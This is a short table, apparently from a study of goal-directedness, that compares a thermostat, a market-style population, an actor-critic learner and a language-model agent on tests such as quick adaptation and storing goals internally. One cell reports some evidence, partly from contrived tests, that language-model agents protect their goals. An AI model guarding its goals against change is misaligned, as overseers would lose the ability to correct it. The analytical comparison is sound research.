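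| Test | Thermostat | Arithmetic-market population | Actor and critic | Language-model agent with a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it adapt quickly when consequences change? | No. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, it cools a cold room | Untested. A calculation suggests roughly 10 to 27 rounds | Yes, after two rounds in the worked example, if both parts keep learning | Sometimes |
| Does it accept a loss now for a later gain? | No. It reacts only to the current temperature | Untested | No, since the critic predicts only the immediate reward | Unclear |
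| Does one goal explain it across settings? | Borderline. A simple reaction explains it equally well | Untested beyond one task and one model | Yes when the rewards change, but not if someone freezes the critic | Yes in one grid task, otherwise unclear |
| Does it protect the goal? | No | Untested. The agents had no way to influence the payment rule | No. It can only choose left or right | Some evidence, partly from contrived tests |
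| Does something inside store the goal and guide action? | Yes, the temperature setting | Only if the program that pays and replaces agents counts as part of it | Partly. The critic stores predicted rewards, which guide the actor | The prompt contains the task, and there is some evidence of internal states that guide the next action |
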